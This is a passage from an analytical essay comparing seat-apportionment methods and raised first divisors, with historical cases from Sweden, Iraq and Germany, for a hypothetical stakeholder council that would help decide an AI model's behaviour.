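|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 100% |
| 35 | 35 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
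| 65 | 35 | 30 | 54% |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 135 | 105 | 30 | 78% |

The large group's quotient for its 35th seat is 70/69, just above the small groups' quotient of 1, so the large group takes the first 35 seats. Its quotient for a 36th seat is 70/71, just below 1, so the next 30 seats all go to small groups. The large group then takes 70 more seats, until its quotient falls below 1/3 and the small groups start winning second seats.

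In the council of 35, the thirty small groups together have 30 percent of the people and a claim to 10.5 seats, but they get none. The large group therefore gets 10.5 seats more than its claim, close to Janson's limit of 10.65 for a group of 70 percent among 31 under Sainte-Laguë. In the council of 65, the large group gets 10.5 seats less than its claim, 35 instead of 45.5, but keeps its majority. It would lose that majority in a council of 70 if it had 60 percent of the people and faced forty groups of 1 percent. Each small group would then get one seat, and the large group would get 30, or 43 percent.

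With 50 seats the overall balance is exactly right, but only half of the small groups get a seat. All thirty have the same quotient, so the organisers would have to draw lots. Real groups are rarely exactly equal in size, so usually the fifteen largest would get the seats, even if the fifteenth had only one person more than the sixteenth.

Largest remainder does better in the smallest councils. With 25 seats, it gives the large group 18 and seven small groups one each, again by lot. With 35 seats, the large group gets 25 and ten small groups get one each. Because largest remainder gives out a fixed number of leftover seats, it can round some of the thirty small groups up and others down. Sainte-Laguë rounds equal groups the same way, except when they tie for the last seats, so the thirty small rounding errors add up instead of cancelling. D'Hondt is the worst of the three here, because the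 large group would take the first 69 seats.

Schuster and colleagues would probably not consider such a case a fair test. They regard results as unreliable when there are fewer than twice as many seats as parties, here fewer than 62, and warn against judging a method by the "pathological artifacts" in that range. Niemeyer and Niemeyer concede that their own examples with tiny parties are extreme, but insist that a method must work well under those conditions too. The first view is reasonable for parliaments, which normally have far more seats than parties. A council meant for discussion may well have 25 or 35 seats and a long list of groups, so its organisers should take the second view.

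### Choosing a council size

Rearranging the formula for the upper threshold gives the size at which a group with share *x* is certain of a seat:

M > (1/x + n − 2)/2.

For H, this means a council of 45 seats. H could win a seat in a council of 39 if the other groups had the most favourable sizes, and in the example it wins one at 42.

| Smallest group's share | Seats needed with 8 groups | Seats needed with 31 groups |
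|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29 | 40 |
| 1% | 54 | 65 |
| 0.5% | 104 | 115 |
| 0.1% | 504 | 515 |

In a council of 100, any group with 1 percent of the people thus wins a seat, however many other groups there are. A lottery for the same 100 seats, as in Frazier's proposal, could leave such a group out.

Enlarging a council is an inefficient way to add one group, though. If the example council grew from 25 seats to 45, H would get one of the twenty new seats. A would get eight, B six, C three, and D and E one each. F and G would gain none, and each group's share of the council's votes would fall from 4 percent to 2.2 percent. G's representation ratio would drop from 1.82 to 1.01, which is closer to proportionality but leaves G with less influence.

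When there are many small groups, the large group may get less than its share instead. With the thirty minorities, 65 seats are enough to include everyone, but the large group does not get its full 70 percent again until there are 100 seats.

The choice of method can matter as much as a group's size in determining when it wins its first seat. Jones and colleagues suggest judging a method's preference for large or small groups by when each group gets its seats as the council grows. H's first seat is the 42nd awarded under Sainte-Laguë and the 80th under D'Hondt. It would be the eighth under Adams' method, which gives every group a seat before any group gets a second. Raising Sainte-Laguë's first divisor to 1.4 would delay H's first seat to the 59th.

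## Raising the first divisor to keep out one-seat groups

Several countries that use the Sainte-Laguë method make a party's first seat harder to win. They replace the first divisor, 1, with a larger number *a*, often 1.4, and leave the later divisors (3, 5, 7 and so on) unchanged. With 1.4, a group without a seat competes with its size divided by 1.4 instead of its full size, but once it has a seat, it competes as before.

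Rojas notes that variants of the method differ only in the point at which they round fractions up. Here that point moves for the first seat alone. If *c* again lies between the last winning quotient and the best losing one, a group of *p* people wins its first seat when p/a > c, which is the same as

p/(2c) > a/2.

To win a first seat, a group's size divided by the common divisor must therefore reach 0.7 if *a* is 1.4, or 0.6 if *a* is 1.2, instead of 0.5. The thresholds for a second and third seat are still 1.5 and 2.5.

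Suppose the claims of many small groups are spread evenly between zero and one seat. Under pure Sainte-Laguë, about half of them win a seat, so together they get roughly the number of seats they are owed. With a first divisor of 1.4, only three in ten win a seat, and together they get about 60 percent of what they are owed. The groups that still win a seat are less over-represented than before, since the smallest has a representation ratio of about 1.4 instead of 2. But on average the method now favors large groups over small ones.

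### Higher thresholds

Both entry thresholds rise. The derivation is the one for the pure method, except that every group now competes for its first seat with its size divided by *a*. In a council of *M* seats and *n* groups, the lower threshold comes from the case where one rival holds all the other seats, and it is

a/(2M − 1 + a(n − 1)).

The upper threshold comes from the case where every rival holds at least two seats, and it is

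a/(2M − n + 1 + a).

The first formula holds for any council with at least two seats. The second is exact if the council has at least 2(n − 1) seats, enough for every other group to hold two. In a smaller council, a group above the share it gives still wins a seat, but the true threshold is somewhat lower. *Om den "naturliga spärren" vid kommunalval*, Janson's note on Swedish municipal elections, gives the upper threshold for a first divisor of 1.4 under almost the same condition, that there are at least twice as many seats as parties.

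With eight groups the condition is 14 seats, so the example council of 25 easily meets it.

| First divisor | Rounded claim needed | Seat possible from | Seat certain above | Seats for A to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.79% | 2.27% | 10, 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.09% | 2.71% | 10, 7, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.38% | 3.15% | 11, 7, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.7 | 0.85 | 2.79% | 3.80% | 11, 7, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
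| 1.9 | 0.95 | 3.05% | 4.23% | 11, 7, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Raising the first divisor to 1.4 also widens the gap between the two thresholds, from about half a percentage point in the pure method to more than three quarters of a point, so organisers can promise a seat to fewer groups in advance.

### What happens to F and G

With a first divisor of 1.2, G's quotient falls from 22 to 18.3, and its seat goes to B, whose quotient for a seventh seat is 20.8. G would lose the seat with any first divisor above about 1.06. F keeps its seat with a quotient of 21.7. The allocation is the same as under the largest remainder method.

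With a first divisor of 1.4, F's quotient is 18.6, and A takes the seat with 19.5. F has 26 people and would have needed 28 to win the seat. The result is the same as under D'Hondt.

The *Report on Electoral Systems* describes the version with 1.4 as more favorable to small parties than D'Hondt, though not excessively so, and as fairer to medium-sized ones. The example is consistent with this, because the two methods give different results as soon as the council grows. With a first divisor of 1.4, F wins the 26th seat, while under D'Hondt it gets no seat until the 34th. Under pure Sainte-Laguë it won the 19th.

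The thirty scattered minorities fare much worse. With a first divisor of 1.4, the group with 70 percent of the people takes 49 seats before any group with 1 percent gets one. A council of 50 would have 49 members from the large group and one from a small group chosen by lot. The pure method gives the large group 35 seats and the small groups 15.

### How an explicit threshold differs

On a council of 25, a legal minimum share can produce the same results as raising the first divisor. Pure Sainte-Laguë with a minimum share of 2.5 percent gives the same council as a first divisor of 1.2, and a minimum share of 3 percent gives the same council as a first divisor of 1.4.

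If the council grew to 60 seats, a first divisor of 1.4 would give two seats to F and one each to G and H, the three smallest groups. The 3 percent threshold would still exclude them, even though F's proportional share would be more than one and a half seats. The raised divisor is milder on a large council because the size a group needs to win its first seat depends on the number of people per seat, which falls as seats are added, while the threshold remains a fixed share of the whole population.

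On a small council, an explicit threshold may have no effect. A group that clears it can compete for seats but may not win one. If the example council had ten seats, E, with 4 percent, would clear a 3 percent threshold but win no seat, even under the pure method.

### Why Sweden chose 1.4

Sweden adopted its first divisor of 1.4 as part of a reform that helped small parties. The country had used D'Hondt since 1911, and smaller parties with different programmes had responded by pooling their votes in electoral cartels to avoid losing seats. In 1949 parliament asked for an inquiry into a more proportional system that would make cartels unnecessary.

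The Swedish government's subsequent bill, *Kungl. Maj:ts proposition nr 175* (1952), sets out the inquiry's reasoning and the government's reply. The inquiry liked the odd-number method but thought it made the first seat too easy to win. It feared that parliament would split into many small parties, making stable governments hard to form. It also thought that a harder first seat would discourage parties from splitting for tactical gain, and would prevent a small party from winning its only seat with far fewer votes than a larger rival needed for one of its own.

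The inquiry considered 1.5 the highest reasonable first divisor, because 1.5 and 3 are in the same ratio as D'Hondt's 1 and 2, but rejected it as too generous to large parties. It instead proposed keeping the pure method and excluding any party whose votes in a constituency were 60 percent or less of the number corresponding to one seat. In the example council, that threshold would be 24 people, so F would pass and G would not.

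The justice minister, Herman Zetterberg, preferred raising the first divisor to setting a separate threshold. A separate threshold depended on the total number of votes, including those for parties that won nothing, and he thought a raised divisor fitted the method better. He also agreed with a county board that screening out the smallest parties before the count marked their votes as inferior. This argument is about appearances, since a first divisor of 1.4 excludes small parties just as firmly. Appearances may still matter to a council that wants excluded groups to accept its decisions, but a raised divisor has the drawback that few people will notice or understand it.

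To choose the first divisor, the government recalculated the seat allocations for the five elections from 1932 to 1948. The bill measures the total difference between the parties' seats, out of 230, and the seats they would have had under nationwide proportionality.

| Rule | Average deviation, in seats |
|---|---|
| D'Hondt without cartels | 17.2 |
| D'Hondt with cartels, as used | 11.8 |
| First divisor 1.5 | 11.2 |
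| First divisor 1.4 | 10.0 |
| First divisor 1.3 | 7.8 |
| Pure method with the 60 percent bar | 7.6 |
| First divisor 1.25 | 6.8 |
| Pure method | 5.0 |

Zetterberg had tested first divisors of 1.25, 1.3 and 1.4, and he chose 1.4, the least proportional. He considered its slightly higher bar to a first seat an advantage because it would counteract fragmentation. At 1.4 the deviation from proportionality was twice that of the pure method, and most of the improvement over the cartel system was lost. These figures hold only if people would have voted the same way under every rule, which he called uncertain. He proposed the change only for the parliamentary term from 1953 to 1956.

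Under the same divisor, the share of the vote a party needed to win its first seat varied widely across the country, because Stockholm had 24 seats and the island of Gotland had three. With five parties, the formula for the lower threshold gives 2.7 percent in Stockholm and 13.2 percent in Gotland.

### Sweden's move to 1.2

Parliament renewed the temporary rule four times, then built it into the system it has used since the 1970 election. That system has a threshold of 4 percent of the national vote, or 12 percent in a single constituency. It also has adjustment seats, now 39 out of 349, which compensate parties above the national threshold for seats they miss in the constituencies. A party that narrowly loses a first seat in several constituencies can therefore get those seats back. A single council has no adjustment seats, so a first divisor of 1.4 would disadvantage its small groups more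 than it disadvantages a Swedish party with 5 percent of the vote.

By 2010 eight parties were in parliament, and the adjustment seats were no longer enough to give each its proportional share. The Social Democrats won three seats too many and the Moderates one, while four smaller parties each won one too few. 2011 års vallagskommitté's *Proportionalitet i val samt förhandsanmälan av partier och kandidater* (2012), a report by a committee with members from all the parliamentary parties, traced the problem to the larger number of parties. Its calculations showed that with two large parties and six just above the threshold, a first divisor of 1.2 carried a much lower risk of such errors than 1.4. Because some risk remained, the committee also proposed taking surplus seats back from over-represented parties, which the lower divisor would make necessary less often.

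Sweden first used both changes in the 2018 election, and International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature* gives 1.2 as the present rule.

The committee's view of municipal councils is more relevant to a small deliberative body. In these councils, the only bar to winning a seat came from the first divisor and the number of seats in each constituency. Zetterberg had chosen this built-in bar sixty years before the committee's proposal, partly because it was less conspicuous than an explicit threshold. The committee objected that the bar varied between municipalities and wanted the law to state it openly. It proposed a threshold of 2 percent in municipalities with a single constituency and 3 percent in the others, along with the lower first divisor.

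Norway still uses a first divisor of 1.4 in its 19 constituencies, where it has no explicit threshold. Parties need 4 percent of the national vote to get a share of its levelling seats, which work much like Sweden's adjustment seats. Denmark used 1.4 for its constituency seats from 1953 to 2005, and Nepal has also adopted it.

### Iraq's changing divisor

Iraq has changed its first divisor repeatedly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), small parties won many seats when Iraq used the pure Sainte-Laguë method in the 2013 provincial elections. The leaders of the large blocs, which had lost seats under that rule, then raised the first divisor for the 2014 national election. Carnegie gives the new divisor as 1.7, but Stewart-Jolley (2021), in *Iraq's electoral system*, gives 1.6, citing reports from the time.

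More parties won seats despite the higher first divisor. Stewart-Jolley counts 42 after the 2014 election, against nine in 2010. Two other changes evidently mattered more than the divisor. The Supreme Court had struck down the 2010 rule that gave leftover seats only to parties that had already won one, and the established coalitions had broken up.

Iraq used a first divisor of 1.7 in 2018. In July 2019, parliament voted to use 1.9 in provincial elections, over the objections of small parties and civil society organisations (Al-Monitor, 2019). At 1.9, a group needs almost a full seat's worth of people to win its first seat. In the example council, the share that guarantees a seat would be 4.23 percent, higher than D'Hondt's 3.85 percent. Iraq seems never to have held an election under this rule, since International IDEA (2023) described the provincial elections planned for late 2023 as the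 first in a decade.

After mass protests in 2019, Iraq abandoned party lists for the 2021 national election. It created 83 small districts and gave the seats in each to the candidates with the most votes, so it used no divisor. Forty independents won seats. In March 2023 parliament voted 206 to 12 to reverse the reform, according to The Irish Times' *Iraq election law poses threat to small parties and independents* (2023). It made each of the 18 provinces a single district again and restored the first divisor of 1.7.

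The national election of November 2025 was the first under the restored rules. Shafaq News' *Iraq's 1.7 threshold* (2025) reports that established blocs dominated the new parliament and that many members elected in 2021 lost their seats. A legal expert, Mohammed Jumaa, told the outlet that a first divisor of 1.7 made it nearly impossible for small lists to win. This seems too strong, given the share of the vote a list needs for its first seat. Provinces have about 18 seats on average, leaving out the nine seats reserved for minorities. In a province of that size, a list needs very roughly 4.8 percent, compared with 2.8 percent under the pure method. One smaller list, Ishraqat Kanoun, doubled its vote and went from six seats to ten, though its leader still wants the first divisor lowered to 1.4.

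Shafaq News attributes the diversity of the 2021 parliament partly to a first divisor of 1.0, but that election used no divisors. Between 2021 and 2025, Iraq changed its voting method and district sizes as well as introducing a first divisor of 1.7, so the losses of small lists can't be blamed on the divisor alone. Recounting the 2025 votes with a first divisor of 1, as Sweden did in 1952 with its earlier elections, would show how many seats the higher divisor moved.

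## Splitting, merging and drawing the groups

The one good technical argument for a raised first divisor is that it discourages large groups from splitting. The pure method gives a whole seat to a group entitled to little more than half of one, so a large group can win extra seats by registering as several small ones. Sweden's inquiry before the 1952 reform raised the concern that parties would split for this reason. A council of stakeholder groups is more exposed to splitting than a parliament, because its groups don't have to campaign under a name that voters recognise.

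### Ten groups of 27

If B divides its 270 people into ten groups of 27, it gets ten seats instead of six, and G loses its only seat. A, C, D and E take the first 13 seats with quotients above 27. B's ten groups take seats 14 to 23, F takes the 24th with 26, and A takes the last with 410/17, or 24.1. D's second quotient (23.3), G's first (22), A's tenth (21.6) and C's fourth (21.4) no longer win seats.

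B can't do better than this. For an eleventh seat it would need eleven groups that each exceed A's 24.1, which would take 275 people.

B gains because a first seat is cheaper than later ones. Let *c* again lie between the last winning quotient and the best losing one. A single group needs at least (2s − 1)c people to hold *s* seats, so six seats cost it 11c. Six groups with one seat each need only 6c between them. If the first divisor is *a*, the cost of *s* separate seats is asc, and splitting is cheaper whenever

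s > 1/(2 − a).

With a first divisor of 1.4, this holds from two seats upward, but the reduction is smaller because six separate seats require 8.4c instead of 6c.

| Rule | B as one group | B's best split | Groups B would form |
|---|---|---|---|
| First divisor 1 | 6 | 10 | ten of 27 |
| First divisor 1.2 | 7 | 10 | ten of 27 |
| First divisor 1.4 | 7 | 8 (9 if it wins a tie) | eight of 33 or 34 (nine of 30) |
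| First divisor 1.9 | 7 | 8 | four of 67 or 68 |
| D'Hondt | 7 | 7 | no split helps |

With a first divisor of 1.4, the eight groups have quotients of at least 33/1.4, or 23.6, and they take A's eleventh seat, which A had won with a quotient of 19.5. If B splits into nine groups of 30, each has a quotient of 30/1.4, or 21.43, exactly equal to C's quotient for its fourth seat. There are then ten equal quotients for nine seats. If the organisers draw lots, B has a one in ten chance of getting all nine.

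Sweden's current divisor of 1.2 has much less effect. Each group of 27 has a quotient of 22.5, which still beats the quotients for F (21.7), A's tenth seat (21.6) and C's fourth seat (21.4).

Raising the first divisor above 1.5 gives no further protection against splitting, because a group can then split into pieces that win two seats each. Winning two seats takes 3c, or 1.5c per seat, whatever the first divisor is, so B still gains a seat at 1.9. A council that adopted Iraq's 1.7 or 1.9 to prevent splitting would only make the first seat harder for honest small groups to win.

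D'Hondt removes the incentive to split. A group needs *c* people for every seat it holds, including the first, so if its pieces would win ten seats in total, the whole group has enough people to win ten as well.

Splitting is risky for a group that misjudges the sizes. If B formed fifteen groups of 18, only five would win seats, one fewer than B gets as a single group. Twenty groups of 13 or 14 would win none. Parties face this risk at every election because they don't know how many votes each list will get, but a stakeholder group whose members are on a register can calculate the result beforehand.

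The other large groups could split as B did. If A formed eleven groups, B seven, C four and D two, each of these would have at least 35 people, and together with E they would fill the council. No group could then gain by dividing further. The result is the D'Hondt allocation, with no seats for F, G or H. Small groups therefore have their own reason to prevent splits, since the generous first seat helps them little if the large groups exploit it too.

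### Which methods reward a merger

*Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems* (Balinski and Young, 1977) defines a method as encouraging coalitions if two parties never lose seats by merging, and as encouraging schisms if they never gain seats by merging. D'Hondt is the only divisor method that both encourages coalitions and gives every party at least its claim rounded down. Adams' method is the only one that both encourages schisms and never gives a party more than its claim rounded up.

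The Sainte-Laguë method is in between. Balinski and Young quote Sainte-Laguë's own view that it "favors neither groupings nor schisms", and point out that he gave no proof. Janson has since shown that two parties of fixed size neither gain nor lose by merging under this method, on average over all council sizes. Under D'Hondt, two small parties that merge gain up to half a seat between them on average. Sainte-Laguë's neutrality on average does little to protect G, however, because B would choose the size of its pieces to suit the actual council size.

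Balinski and Young also show that Sainte-Laguë, D'Hondt and largest remainder are all stable, meaning that a merger of two parties changes their joint total by at most one seat. A gain of four seats from splitting B into ten groups is consistent with this, because reuniting the groups takes nine mergers, each of which can reduce their joint total by one seat.

The small parties in Niemeyer and Niemeyer's example of a sudden swing show the same effect. They win four seats separately but would win two as a single party with a claim of 2.09.

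Balinski and Young think it is an advantage for a parliament if its method of allocating seats rewards mergers, because this promotes political stability. They recommend D'Hondt or a method of their own that never gives a party more seats than its claim rounded up. A council that decides how an AI model behaves doesn't have to keep a government in office, and one of its purposes is to hear differing views, so it has less reason to want its groups to merge.

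### One seat for two groups

Raising the first divisor makes splitting less attractive to B, but it also pushes F and G to merge. Together they have 48 people.

| Rule | Seats for F and G apart | Seats for F and G together |
|---|---|---|
| First divisor 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First divisor 1.2 | 1 (F's) | 1 |
| First divisor 1.4 | 0 | 1 |
| D'Hondt | 0 | 1 |

With a first divisor of 1.4, their joint quotient is 34.3, and they take A's eleventh seat. Under the pure method, they would lose a seat to B by merging.

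Real parties face similar choices. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) looks at Poland's 2023 election, held under D'Hondt, in which three opposition parties considered a joint list but ran separately. They won 157, 65 and 26 seats. The paper adds up their votes in each region and finds that all three could have gained from running together. It also proposes a way to divide such gains based on the Shapley value, which credits each partner with its average contribution over every order in which the partners could join.

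F and G get no seats separately but one seat together, so the ordinary Shapley value gives each of them half a seat, although F is larger. Since they can't split the seat, they would have to take turns holding it or choose a member together. If they choose by majority vote, F's 26 people can always outvote G's 22.

G might not find a partner. Janson calculates that under D'Hondt, partners typically share the gain from an alliance in proportion to their size, so a party does best with the smallest partner that is still useful. He has not proved this rigorously, but the same reasoning applies with a first divisor of 1.4. F needs only two more people to win a seat. H can supply twelve and would have a weaker claim to the seat than G, so F has a reason to choose H, which would leave G with nothing.

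Whether a shared seat represents both groups depends on what the council is deciding. Suppose F were deaf people and G blind people. One member could speak for both on whether a model should adapt its answers to a user's disability. But on whether the model should answer by voice or with pictures by default, the two groups would want opposite things, and the member's vote could represent only one of them. On such questions the shared seat might even do harm, because the council could wrongly believe it had heard from both groups.

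Before approving a merger, organisers could ask each group separately about the main items on the agenda. One member can represent both groups if their answers mostly agree, as long as that member reports any disagreement. If the answers mostly conflict, the merged group may be large enough to qualify for a seat, but one member couldn't represent both groups.

### Who decides what a group is

So far the eight groups have been fixed. Political parties form themselves and voters determine their size, but someone has to define stakeholder groups and count their members. Those decisions can move more seats than the choice between 1 and 1.4 as the first divisor.

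Demographic categories are the most familiar basis for drawing groups. Organisers can often check their sizes against a census, and a large group cannot easily invent new ones. But people of the same age, sex or region may disagree about almost everything an AI council discusses, and organisers tend to choose categories for which data already exist. In the 2023 experiment with a public constitution, Anthropic's researchers could not match their sample to the population by race because they depended on the survey company's tracking tools. A council that relied on the same data to define its demographic groups would have had no racial groups.

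Self-declared membership lets people decide which group they belong to. This respects how they see themselves and can reveal groups missing from official lists. But it also makes a group's seat depend on its members' willingness to register. G has 22 members and needs 21 to keep its seat, so it would lose the seat if two of them preferred not to disclose a disability or a religion. A few missing names affect large groups far less.

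A third possibility is to let software find the groups in people's opinions. Polis, the platform used in the 2023 experiment, places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map. It then divides the map into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that needs the number of clusters set in advance. *The Computational Democracy Project's Opinion Groups*, a page from the nonprofit behind Polis, says the software picks the number with the best silhouette coefficient, a measure of how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the next one. The page also says there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups.

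This approach usefully groups people by the views that the council is supposed to represent. But the software limits the number of groups in advance. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each, found that Polis considers only two to five groups. Of the 114 conversations with a reported number of groups, 85 had two and only three had five.

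Even within that range, the number of groups depends partly on earlier calculations, because Polis updates its clusters as votes arrive and starts each update from the previous one. When Gelauff recalculated the number from the final votes alone, his result matched the reported one in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in nine. He doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct, and nobody could say which of the two should determine the seats on a council.

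Both ends of the range occur in consultations about AI. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that Polis found five opinion groups in a deliberation on AI regulation by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese participation project. Anthropic's experiment produced two groups, shown with 708 and 386 members, although these figures add up to more than the reported total of 1,002 participants. With 25 seats, the two groups would get 16 and nine under either Sainte-Laguë or D'Hondt. Both groups would easily win a first seat, because the clustering had already merged every smaller group into them.

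The number of groups also affected the content of that constitution. Anthropic's researchers ranked statements by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed. A third or fourth group would have changed the ranking, since its opposition could have lowered the scores of statements that the first two liked. Adding groups also lowers the scores of statements with broad support. With 90 percent support in every group, a statement scores 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.66 if there are four. The researchers chose their cut-off, 0.723, to get a certain number of ideas, so with four groups they would have lowered it.

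Clusters are a poor basis for seats on a council that wants to hear very small groups. H's twelve people could all hold the same unusual view and still end up in a cluster of several hundred. Clusters also have no members' meeting or spokesperson, so somebody else would have to choose their representatives. They are more useful for checking a list of groups, because they can show that two listed groups think alike or that a large one is deeply divided.

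### People who belong to two groups

Most people belong to more than one group, and how we count them can change who gets a seat. Suppose ten of B's 270 people also belong to H.

| How the ten people count | B | H | H's seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in B | 270 | 12 | 0 |
| Half in each | 265 | 17 | 0 |
| Only in H | 260 | 22 | 1 |
| Fully in both | 270 | 22 | 1 |

When H wins, C loses its fourth seat, although none of the ten people belongs to C. B keeps six seats in every case, which gives it another way to manipulate the result. It could ask ten loyal members to register with H and, if they had enough influence there, gain a friendly vote without losing a seat. Counting people fully in each group they join is worse, because someone who joins five groups counts five times.

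*Approval-Based Apportionment* (2019) deals with a similar problem in elections where voters can approve several parties. It describes a rule that assigns each voter to one of the parties they approve so that the strongest party has as many votes as possible. The aim is to concentrate power in a few large parties and make governing easier. Here, the rule would put the ten people in B and leave H without a seat, the opposite of what a council for small groups needs.

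The fairest simple rule is to count each person once and let them choose a group or divide their weight among several. To make it harder for groups to lend each other members, organisers could fix these choices well before they announce the number of seats, and limit how often people can switch.

They also have to decide what to count. If size means the number of people who use the model, groups with poor access to it count as smaller. Suppose only half the people in E, F, G and H use it, while everyone in the larger groups does. Under pure Sainte-Laguë, groups A to E then get 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1 seats, and F and G lose theirs. The developer would probably also hold the usage records, which would give it some control over who sits on the council.

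Counting everyone the model affects fits the purpose of such a council better, since a model can affect people who never use it, such as job applicants whose letters it screens. Anthropic's researchers observe that the people a system harms most are well placed to recognise the harm. But almost anyone can claim to be affected, and there is no obvious way to compare a serious effect on twelve people with a slight one on 400. A headcount is cruder but easier to verify. Organisers could choose which groups to list by how the model affects them, then measure each group's size by headcount.

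### Can registration rules replace the higher divisor?

A council can deal with splitting directly by controlling which groups may register. If its organisers list B as one group and keep the list fixed for the term, B gets six seats and G keeps its seat under the pure method. The council then doesn't need a safeguard against B that would also disadvantage honest small groups.

A minimum group size would not work. B's pieces have 27 people each, while F has 26 and G has 22, so any minimum that excludes the pieces also excludes F and G. Raising the first divisor has the same weakness, because its effect also depends only on group size. Counting each person once doesn't help either, because nobody belongs to more than one of B's ten groups.

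The organisers need to know whether groups are separate. They could treat several groups as one claimant if the groups share leaders or funding, or recently broke away from the same organisation. B's ten groups would then keep their names but divide six seats. Anthropic's researchers applied the same principle to ideas when they merged duplicate statements in the 2023 experiment.

A group that wants to separate could still get its own place by showing that its members differ from the rest on questions before the council. An opinion survey or a Polis conversation would provide some evidence, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because B could coach its members to answer differently. But B may really contain ten communities with little in common, and treating them as one group would then deny each of them a voice. The organisers would have to judge, and excluded groups would need a way to appeal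 to someone else.

A fixed list also moves the power to split and merge from the groups to whoever writes the list. Under the pure method, an organiser who combines F and G as "other minorities" takes a seat from them and gives it to B. An organiser who divides B into ten regional groups gives B four more seats. If the AI developer writes the list, it can shape the council without changing any votes. An independent body should therefore draw up the groups, publish its reasons, and finish before anyone calculates how each version would allocate the seats. New groups could apply at set times, so that people overlooked in the original list aren't permanently shut out.

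For a council with a known list of groups, registration with these safeguards is a better defence than a first divisor of 1.4. Registration can stop B's split completely. The higher divisor still lets B gain a seat by splitting, and it excludes F and G even if nobody tries to cheat. The divisor makes more sense where anyone may register a group and no one is trusted or has the resources to judge which groups are real.

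## Whether keeping out one-seat groups can be justified

If registration rules can stop large groups from splitting, organisers need some other reason to exclude a group like F or G. Legislators in two German states have offered several since 2007, and the states' constitutional courts have examined nearly all of them. Those cases were about parties in municipal elections and don't bind the organisers of an AI council. But the judges had to decide how much a small group's lucky seat harms everyone else, and the organisers face the same question.

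### Reasons to exclude

Under pure Sainte-Laguë, G has a claim to 0.55 of a seat and gets a whole seat, which gives it a representation ratio of 1.82. Legislators in North Rhine-Westphalia used the same example in 2024, when they replaced Sainte-Laguë in municipal elections. They contrasted it with a party that has a claim to 19.3 seats and gets 20, for a ratio of only 1.04. Both parties gain from rounding, but the small party's voters get nearly twice their share of influence. In VerfGH NRW (2025), the state constitutional court's judgment on this change, the state parliament listed 41 cases from the 2020 elections in which a party or local voters' group won a seat with a claim below 0.75, with ratios as high as 1.98.

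Hesse's government had a more practical worry when it proposed a return to D'Hondt in 2025. The judgment of the Staatsgerichtshof des Landes Hessen (2026), that state's constitutional court, quotes the bill. According to the government, the growing number of members who are their party's only representative lengthens agendas and meetings and takes up staff time, which is hard on councillors who serve as volunteers. It also feared that tiny parties would cast the deciding votes between larger blocs and so gain influence far greater than their share of the vote.

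### Reasons to include

A ratio of 1.82 looks less extreme when compared with giving the group no seat, because one seat is closer than none to any claim of more than half a seat.

This doesn't quite settle the matter, because another group has to go without the seat. One can defend giving G's seat to B, as the largest remainder method does, but giving F's seat to A, as a first divisor of 1.4 does, is much harder to defend because it leaves both groups further from their claims.

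This gets worse over repeated terms because stakeholder groups change size slowly. Over four terms, F and G would have a combined claim to 4.8 seats and get none, while A and B would hold the extra seats each time. The pure method treats H similarly, though H's claim is smaller.

### A full claim for the first seat

North Rhine-Westphalia had a 5 percent threshold for its municipal and district councils until 1999, when the constitutional court struck it down. After the 1994 election, 44 councillors were the only members of their party or voters' group on their councils. There were 241 after the 1999 election and 195 after the 2004 election, out of nearly 17,000 seats. Early in 2007 the state government told parliament that it had no evidence of serious disruption to the councils' work.

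A month later the same government proposed a bill that replaced largest remainder with Sainte-Laguë but added a new hurdle by changing the rounding for parties that would win only one seat. Such a party's votes, divided by the common divisor, had to come to at least 0.75 instead of 0.5. A parliamentary committee later raised the minimum to 1.0. In the modified method, these two minimums correspond to first divisors of 1.5 and 2. The government argued that a party below the minimum had too little support among voters to deserve a seat at other parties' expense.

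In the example council, the rule would exclude even E, because its 40 people divided by the common divisor of about 42 come to only 0.95. The law then removed the excluded parties and repeated the calculation for the others. Repeating it here would give 11 seats to A, eight to B, four to C and two to D, and the 100 people in the four smallest groups would have no member.

The Ecological Democratic Party, a small party with seats in seven councils, took the parliament to court after calculating that it would have lost its place in four of them. In the municipality of Verl it had won 2.596 percent of the vote and would have needed about 2.6 percent. The parliament replied that the excluded parties were losing only a privilege, because pure Sainte-Laguë gives one seat to a party with half a seat's worth of votes and also to a party with 1.49 seats' worth, nearly three times as many votes.

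The court ruled for the party in VerfGH NRW (2008). It did not object to Sainte-Laguë itself. Every method involves rounding, and where no method is clearly the only right one, a parliament may choose among them and accept the resulting inequality. But if the parliament modifies a method in a way that makes votes less equal, it must show either that the change corrects an imbalance beyond what is normal for the method or that there is a "compelling" reason for it, such as keeping the council able to function.

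The full-claim rule met neither condition. Sainte-Laguë rounds up from one half for every party, so a seat for a claim below 1.0 is a normal result. The parliament needed facts showing what trouble it expected if it wanted to rely on the councils' ability to function, and it had not even made clear that this was its reason. The judges accepted that a council with more groups usually takes longer to form an opinion, but they refused to treat this as a malfunction, because democracy requires people with different positions to confront one another and find compromises.

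The court ruled only on a minimum of 1.0. A first divisor of 1.4 sets a lower minimum of 0.7, but it departs from the same rounding rule, so the same test would presumably apply.

### How the Rock method works

North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament next wrote a 2.5 percent threshold into the state constitution, and in 2017 the VerfGH NRW struck it down for municipal and district councils. In 2024 the Christian Democrats (CDU), the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens proposed replacing the allocation method instead, and parliament approved their proposal by 145 votes to 19.

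The new method, named after its inventor, Rock, differs from largest remainder only in how it awards the leftover seats. It divides each party's full claim by that claim rounded up and gives the leftover seats to the parties with the highest results, whereas largest remainder compares only the fractional parts of the claims.

| Group | Ideal claim | Rounded up | Claim divided by rounded-up claim | Seats under Rock |
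|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.25 | 11 | 0.932 | 11 |
| B | 6.75 | 7 | 0.964 | 7 |
| C | 3.75 | 4 | 0.938 | 4 |
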